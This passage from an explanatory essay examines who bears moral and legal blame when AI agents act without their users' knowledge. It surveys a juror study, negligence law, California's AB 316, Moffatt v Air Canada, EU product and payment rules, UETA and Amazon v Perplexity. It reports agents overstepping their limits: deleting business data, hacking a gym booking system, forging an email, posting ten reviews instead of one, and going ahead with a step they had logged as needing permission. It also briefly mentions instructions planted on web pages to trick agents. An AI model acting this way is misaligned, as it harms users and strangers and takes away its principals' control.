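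In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They asked about legal fault, which is narrower than moral blame. Just over a third gave the AI some fault in at least one of the two cases they judged. One juror gave it 65 per cent of the fault because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first."

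The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror had given 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. In the second round, this juror gave the victim 25 per cent, the company 30 and the user 45. The victim would now have received less compensation, despite having done nothing different. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim instead of the company. Much of this may be because scaling up everyone's share to replace the AI's raises theirs too. But in 26 of the 95 cases where Nguyen and colleagues could check, the user or the victim got a larger share of the fault than scaling up would explain.

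Where philosophers find no one responsible, people may still blame whoever is nearby, including someone who had no more control than before. A developer that encourages the public to blame "the AI" could benefit from this, because people won't necessarily shift the blame back to the developer when the AI turns out to be unable to bear it.

### When the agent recorded that it should have asked

In IMDA's invented case, Alice's agent recorded that its hack was high-impact and that it would normally have consulted her. If a human assistant had written this, it would count heavily against him, because it would show that he knew the rule and broke it. But the record can't make an AI agent more blameworthy if AI agents can't be blamed at all. The record may not even show why the agent acted, since a language model's written reasoning can differ from the process that led to its choice.

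The record doesn't count against Alice either. She had told the agent to ask and was presumably asleep, and she doesn't know what is in a log she hasn't read.

The developer is in a weaker position, because the record suggests that the system had already classified the step as one that needs permission. The developer therefore can't easily say that nobody could have identified it in advance. Matthias thought we could learn what a neural network contains only by watching how it behaves. Written reasoning is an imperfect exception, because other software can read it before the next step runs and hold any step the model has labeled high-impact. If such a check was easy to add and the developer knew that agents sometimes proceed despite their own warnings, leaving it out was careless. If the developer had seen similar records in testing and released the agent anyway, the developer is clearly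 to blame. But a single record found after the first accident of its kind shows what the developer should fix next, not that the developer was to blame.

The same reasoning can apply to a user. If Alice had read entries like this after earlier errands and kept giving the agent the same access, she would have known what it does when she is asleep, and she would share the blame.

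## Who pays under the law

Alice may be morally blameless and still face a legal claim from the cloud company. She might try to pass that claim on to whoever supplied the agent. If the agent had also spent her money, she might try to recover it from the seller or her bank. Her ignorance of the plan counts differently in each dispute. Most of the rules are much older than AI agents. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reports that courts have largely yet to confront runaway AI, so lawyers are partly guessing how judges will apply the old rules.

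### When a stranger sues the user

Someone who loses out because of another person's agent will often have to sue for negligence. In common-law countries such as England and Australia, she must show that the defendant owed her a duty to take care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused her a kind of loss for which the law gives damages.

A reasonable person guards only against risks he could foresee, and if he is careless, he pays only for the kinds of harm he could have foreseen. He pays even if he could not have foreseen how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963, workmen left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned a boy who had been playing there. The boy won because anyone could have expected a child to burn himself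 on a lamp, even though the explosion was unforeseeable.

So Leah's ignorance of the email to the market organiser is not in itself a defence. A judge would ask whether a reasonable person who sent an agent to get a pitch at a full market would have expected it to harm another stallholder, and what that person would have done about the risk. Leah would probably fail this test if she wrote "Just get me a pitch, I don't want to know how", but would probably pass if she told the agent to fill in the form and not contact anyone.

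Ruth has a second problem, whatever Leah knew. English courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from injury or damage to property. Ruth's €400 of lost profit is purely financial. Her cheese did spoil, but only because she had nowhere to sell it. A trader can also sue someone who wrongfully interferes with her dealings with somebody else, but only if that person intended to harm her, and Leah did not. The stranger in the gym queue lost no money or property, so a negligence claim would be hopeless.

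Jeannie Paterson, who directs the University of Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics, takes a firmer view of the gym case. She says she is responsible if she deploys an agent and it harms somebody, because the harm was foreseeable even if she did not intend it. Digi24's *Primul incident de hacking automatizat din Australia ridică o întrebare* relays her comments from The Guardian. In her example, a user asks an agent to review a rented home after a bad stay. The agent posts ten reviews instead of one, and the landlord's rating collapses. Paterson thinks the user has probably taken part in a fraud and may have defamed the landlord.

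This is a good guide for deployers, but the conclusion depends on the harm being foreseeable, and some harms will not be. Paterson herself sees considerable legal uncertainty. Bird could fairly say in April that he had never heard of an agent doing this, but a user who sends one to get a place in a full class today has been warned, including by ASD, that agents may find shortcuts or loopholes.

### "The AI did it on its own"

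If Leah's human assistant had forged the email against her orders, she could argue that he caused the loss, because courts sometimes treat one person's deliberate wrong as breaking the causal chain from another's earlier carelessness. In California, she can't make the same argument about her AI agent. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in defence that the AI did so autonomously. Users are not automatically liable for everything their agents do, because defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else shares the fault.

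In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could claim the reduction after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow, and Air Canada refused to pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument, found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

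Mallesons' *Agentic AI* advises Australian organisations to assume they will be liable for what their agents do, based partly on this ruling. The law firm knew of no Australian case on the point. The firm explains that employers are generally not liable for employees who go off "on a frolic of their own", such as a delivery driver who takes the van to a party and hits someone on the way. But an AI agent is an IT system, not an employee, so a deployer may not be able to rely on this limit.

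The advice is prudent, but it doesn't mean that deployers are always liable. The frolic rule limits an employer's liability for wrongs that somebody else commits. If an AI agent can't commit a legal wrong, the deployer can't be liable for the agent's wrong, and the injured person has to show that the deployer was careless or broke some other duty. The Air Canada ruling fits this, since the tribunal found the airline itself at fault. The ruling is a limited precedent, though, because the tribunal mostly hears small claims, its decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot had only given a customer bad information.

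English lawyers have reached a similar position. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* discusses it alongside the Hugging Face attack of the same month. According to Pinsent Masons, the statement focuses on human decisions, such as whether people tested a system and understood its limits, and sets out several ways someone could be liable without intending harm. It does not bind the courts, but they may well follow it.

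### Ignorance and the criminal law

Ignorance helps a user much more against a criminal charge. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, Australia's Criminal Code sets maximum prison terms of two years for unauthorised access to restricted data and ten years for unauthorised changes that impair data. For either offence, a prosecutor must prove that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. A Victoria Police spokesperson said Bird's case did not appear to involve an offence, according to Digi24.

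Could a court treat the agent's knowledge as Bird's? Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises an argument by the law professor Daniel Gervais and his co-author John Nay that the law can attribute intent without first deciding whether an AI is a person. Courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay propose that judges consider factors such as how far the system departed from a human's instructions and how persistently it pursued its goal.

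Attributing an AI's knowledge to whoever it acts for seems more useful against companies than against individuals. Courts attribute employees' knowledge to a company because the company could not otherwise know anything. Bird is a person, so a court can ask what he himself knew. It would be harsh to imprison him for reasoning that occurred only in his software.

### When the user turns to the developer

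Suppose Leah has paid Ruth €550, either because a court ordered it or because it seemed decent, and now wants the money back from the company that sold her the agent. Her complaint against the company is partly that she didn't know about the email, since she could have stopped it if the agent had shown it to her.

TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’* reports a British survey in which 40 per cent thought the company that built an agent should be responsible if the agent broke the law, and 18 per cent chose the person using it. The data came from a public relations agency for security companies. The lawyer Jonathan Armstrong warned that users will usually be responsible for the AI they use, sometimes even when it does something they didn't expect.

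Leah could argue that the developer was negligent. Paterson thinks developers who leave out basic safeguards could be liable, because a product should be reasonably safe. Many scholars doubt that ordinary tort law can cope with systems this opaque and unpredictable. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, calls this attitude technological exceptionalism. The doubt is weakest when the developer knew the risks. Legal experts told The Indian Express that AI companies would clearly be responsible in some cases, such as when executives understood the risks their models were predicted to pose. But Leah's loss, like Ruth's, is purely financial, so a negligence claim may fail however careless the developer was.

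In the European Union, an injured person might claim under the new Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, including software such as AI systems that people use over the internet. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it when it is likely.

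The Directive covers only some losses:

- death and personal injury, including psychological harm that a doctor can recognise
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data, unless the data is used for professional purposes.

If an agent tidying a man's laptop wipes his family photographs and a specialist charges €600 to recover them, he can claim the €600 under the Directive. But the Directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as Leah's €550, Ruth's lost profit and Nadia's €180 ticket, or the loss of business data, such as the PocketOS database. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. That may protect the volunteers behind a project like OpenClaw, but not a company that builds the software into a product it sells. The Directive therefore does little for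 the errands people give agents now, and will matter most when agents control cars, medicines or heating.

Where the Directive applies, users keep their claim even if they did not know what the agent planned to do. A court can reduce the compensation if the user's own fault contributed to the damage, so someone who told the agent to delete everything without checking might get less. The manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable mishap in the manual, because a warning does not make a defective product safe. It also cannot exclude this liability by contract.

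### What the contract makes of it

Where the Directive doesn't apply, the developer will rely on the contract. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms so that business customers are "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. That wording makes it hard for a customer to argue that she isn't responsible because nobody told her what the agent was going to do.

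Such a term divides losses only between the provider and its customer. Ruth never agreed to it, so it can't stop her from suing the provider directly. It may well hold between the two companies, although English law, for example, lets courts strike out some exclusions in standard terms if they are unreasonable. Consumers have more protection. Under EU law, unfair terms do not bind them, and a digital service must have the qualities they can reasonably expect. If it doesn't, they can ask the supplier to fix it and, failing that, claim a price reduction or end the contract. Compensation for further losses depends on national law.

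Leah has no legal department and no power to negotiate, but the law will probably treat her as a business because she sells ceramics and used the agent for her trade. The terms then give her the same position as a bank with its own lawyers.

Legislators could decide that users should bear none of these losses. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how a car drives while it is driving itself, and puts duties on the company behind the system. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, look to that Act for lessons about AI agents. The comparison is limited because the government must first authorise a self-driving system and the conditions in which it may drive, whereas a user can send an agent to any website.

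*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes a discussion draft that US Senator Mark Warner released on 29 June. The draft would instead give shopping agents fiduciary duties to consumers, so that a platform's own assistant could no longer favour the platform at the shopper's expense. A user whose agent quietly chose the $450 offer over the $425 one would then have a legal complaint. Goodman thinks the conditions for this are not yet in place, since agents would have to understand a consumer's particular interests, and consumers would have to understand what their agents do.

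### Purchases the user did not know about

Suppose Dana, who lives in Ohio, asks her agent to reorder printer ink. It buys the ink and signs her up for a $240 yearly supply plan, which she discovers on her bank statement. She could ask the seller to cancel the plan or ask her bank to reverse the payment.

The seller will probably rely on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. An "electronic agent" is a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. Dana therefore can't get out of the contract simply because she never saw the order.

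Under section 14 a contract can exist, but this one binds Dana only if the order is attributable to her. Under section 9, it is attributable to her if it was her act. The official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool and start from the general rule that whoever uses a tool is responsible for its results. But the drafters were thinking of programs that follow fixed instructions. They foresaw that AI might one day let such programs act autonomously, and expected courts to adapt the law. Dana could argue that her instruction didn't authorise a plan she never mentioned. The seller could answer that it saw only an ordinary order from her account.

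The Act's rule on mistakes won't help Dana, because her own agent made the error. Section 10 lets a person undo an error she made while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a website that gave her no chance to correct it. A 2010 federal law on online subscriptions may help her more. It requires sellers to disclose the main terms and get the customer's express informed consent before charging her for a plan that renews unless she cancels. An agent's tick in a box Dana never saw is probably not her informed consent. If it isn't, her ignorance matters a great deal. However, the Federal Trade Commission and the states enforce this law, and Dana cannot sue under it herself.

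A buyer might also plead mistake when the price is absurd. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that the two sides' software had made at about 250 times the market rate for a cryptocurrency. The majority looked at what the programmer of the software that profited had known or believed when he wrote it. They found that he had not been exploiting a mistake he knew about, and upheld the contracts. On this reasoning, someone whose agent overpays would have to show that a person on the other side knew of the error or set out to profit from such errors.

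European consumers often have a simpler remedy. They can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so a buyer can return an unwanted coat whether or not she knew her agent was ordering it. The right does not cover air tickets or hotel rooms booked for specific dates, so it would not have helped Nadia with her early flight or her Lisbon hotel.

The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for legislators, published non-binding model rules in 2025 on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. Broadly, the rules treat an assistant's acts as the consumer's, so that sellers can rely on an order, and require the assistant's design to keep the consumer in control. This combination is sensible because a seller can't tell what a buyer has seen, but the company that designs the assistant can make sure the buyer sees the order before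 it goes out.

### Asking the bank for the money

If Dana's agent paid with her debit card, federal Regulation E governs her claim against the bank. The regulation limits a customer's losses from unauthorised transfers. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave access to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the official commentary, a customer whose relative or colleague spends more than she allowed is fully liable until she gives the bank that notice.

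The rule refers to a "person", which an AI agent is not, but treating the agent as a tool doesn't help Dana, because she would then have made the payment herself. The $50 cap on losses from unauthorised use of a credit card similarly doesn't apply if the card's user had actual, implied or apparent authority. An American who connects her card to an agent is therefore likely to be liable for any unexpected payments it makes, at least until she has disconnected it and told her bank.

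Dana would have a better case if a criminal had tricked the agent into paying him by planting instructions on a web page. Clayton Utz's *The Secret Agent* lists manipulation by malicious actors among the reasons agents may behave unlawfully. Dana would not have given the criminal access herself, but the bank could reply that she gave access to the software he tricked.

Under EU law, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the way she and her bank have agreed, and the bank must normally refund any unauthorised payment. But the payer bears the whole loss if she was grossly negligent in protecting her security codes. If Nadia gave her agent the codes so that it could approve payments while she slept, the bank could argue that she had consented through the agent, or that handing over the codes was grossly negligent. TechRadar reports that many banks have reminded customers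 not to give agents their banking credentials, and a customer who has read such a reminder will find it hard to argue that she was careful with her codes.

### When the shop has forbidden the agent

A shop may not want an AI agent to make a purchase, even if the user is happy with it. In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that shops for the user. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store. Perplexity chose not to disclose the assistant in the line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Disclosure would have let Amazon block the assistant. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation.

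Amazon won at first. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in March a district judge relied on a 2016 ruling about Power Ventures, a company that had its users' permission to send messages through their Facebook accounts. The appeals court in that case held that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had told Power Ventures to stop, and it found the company liable for continuing.

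On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. The court considered whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all, and did not decide that a user's permission outweighs a shop's refusal. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the user's computer and send back instructions, but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The assistant can't be the one accessing Amazon's computers either, because the Act applies to persons and the assistant is a tool. So on these facts, the user accessed them with the assistant's help.

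The decision concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win, and the case has gone back to the district court. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the judges did not overturn the Power Ventures ruling. Shops can still enforce their terms of service and bring other claims in contract or tort, according to Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard* (2026). Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

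If the user is the one who accesses a website, she is also the obvious defendant when her agent goes somewhere it shouldn't. She might still have a defence, because the Act covers only intentional access. Bird meant his agent to use the gym's booking system, but he says he did not mean it to cancel anyone's place. The opinion concerned shopping that users had asked for, so it doesn't settle how a court should treat a step the user knew nothing about. A private claim under the Act also requires losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and losing a place in a pilates class will not meet that threshold.

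### A bill to make companies pay

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the same anti-hacking law to AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two main rules. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable, both civilly and criminally, if it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators have introduced the bill. It has not become law, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI.

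According to MeriTalk's description, an operator needs to know only that the agent is running, not what it is planning. That would make ignorance a much weaker defence than it is under the Australian code. "Recklessly" is harder to apply. A person is reckless if he knows of a risk and takes it anyway, and it is unclear how a prosecutor would prove that software did this. If courts applied the word to the operator instead, a user who had never heard of agents hacking would still have a defence. It also matters whether "operator" includes someone like Bird, who runs an agent at home, since the senators have mostly talked about large companies.

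The rules differ by country and by type of claim, but none makes the user's ignorance a complete defense against everyone who might claim money from her.

| Rule | Who pays | Does it help the user that she did not know the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (common-law countries) | Whoever was careless: user, deployer or developer | Only if a reasonable person would not have foreseen that kind of harm |
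| Assembly Bill 316 (California) | Whoever is liable under other rules | She can't plead that the AI acted autonomously, but can still argue that she took care |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (British Columbia) | The company that put the chatbot on its website | No, the company had to take care that its answers were accurate |
| Computer offences in the Criminal Code (Australia) | Nobody pays, but an offender can go to prison | Yes, a prosecutor must prove knowledge |
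| Product Liability Directive (EU, from 9 December 2026) | The manufacturer, for injury and for damage to private property or data | She can claim without having known, but her own fault can reduce the sum |
| One provider's commercial terms (2026) | The business customer, as between her and the provider | Probably not |
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, section 14 (US) | Usually the user, if the order is attributable to her | Not by itself |
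| Regulation E (US debit payments) | The user who handed over access | No, until she tells her bank to stop the payments |
| Payment services law (EU) | The bank, unless the user consented or was grossly negligent | Sometimes, but less if she gave the agent her codes |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act after *Amazon v. Perplexity* (US) | Possibly the user, as the one who accessed the site | Perhaps, since the access must be intentional |
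| AI Agent Accountability Act (US bill, not law) | Operators and developers | Probably little, if she knew that the agent was running |
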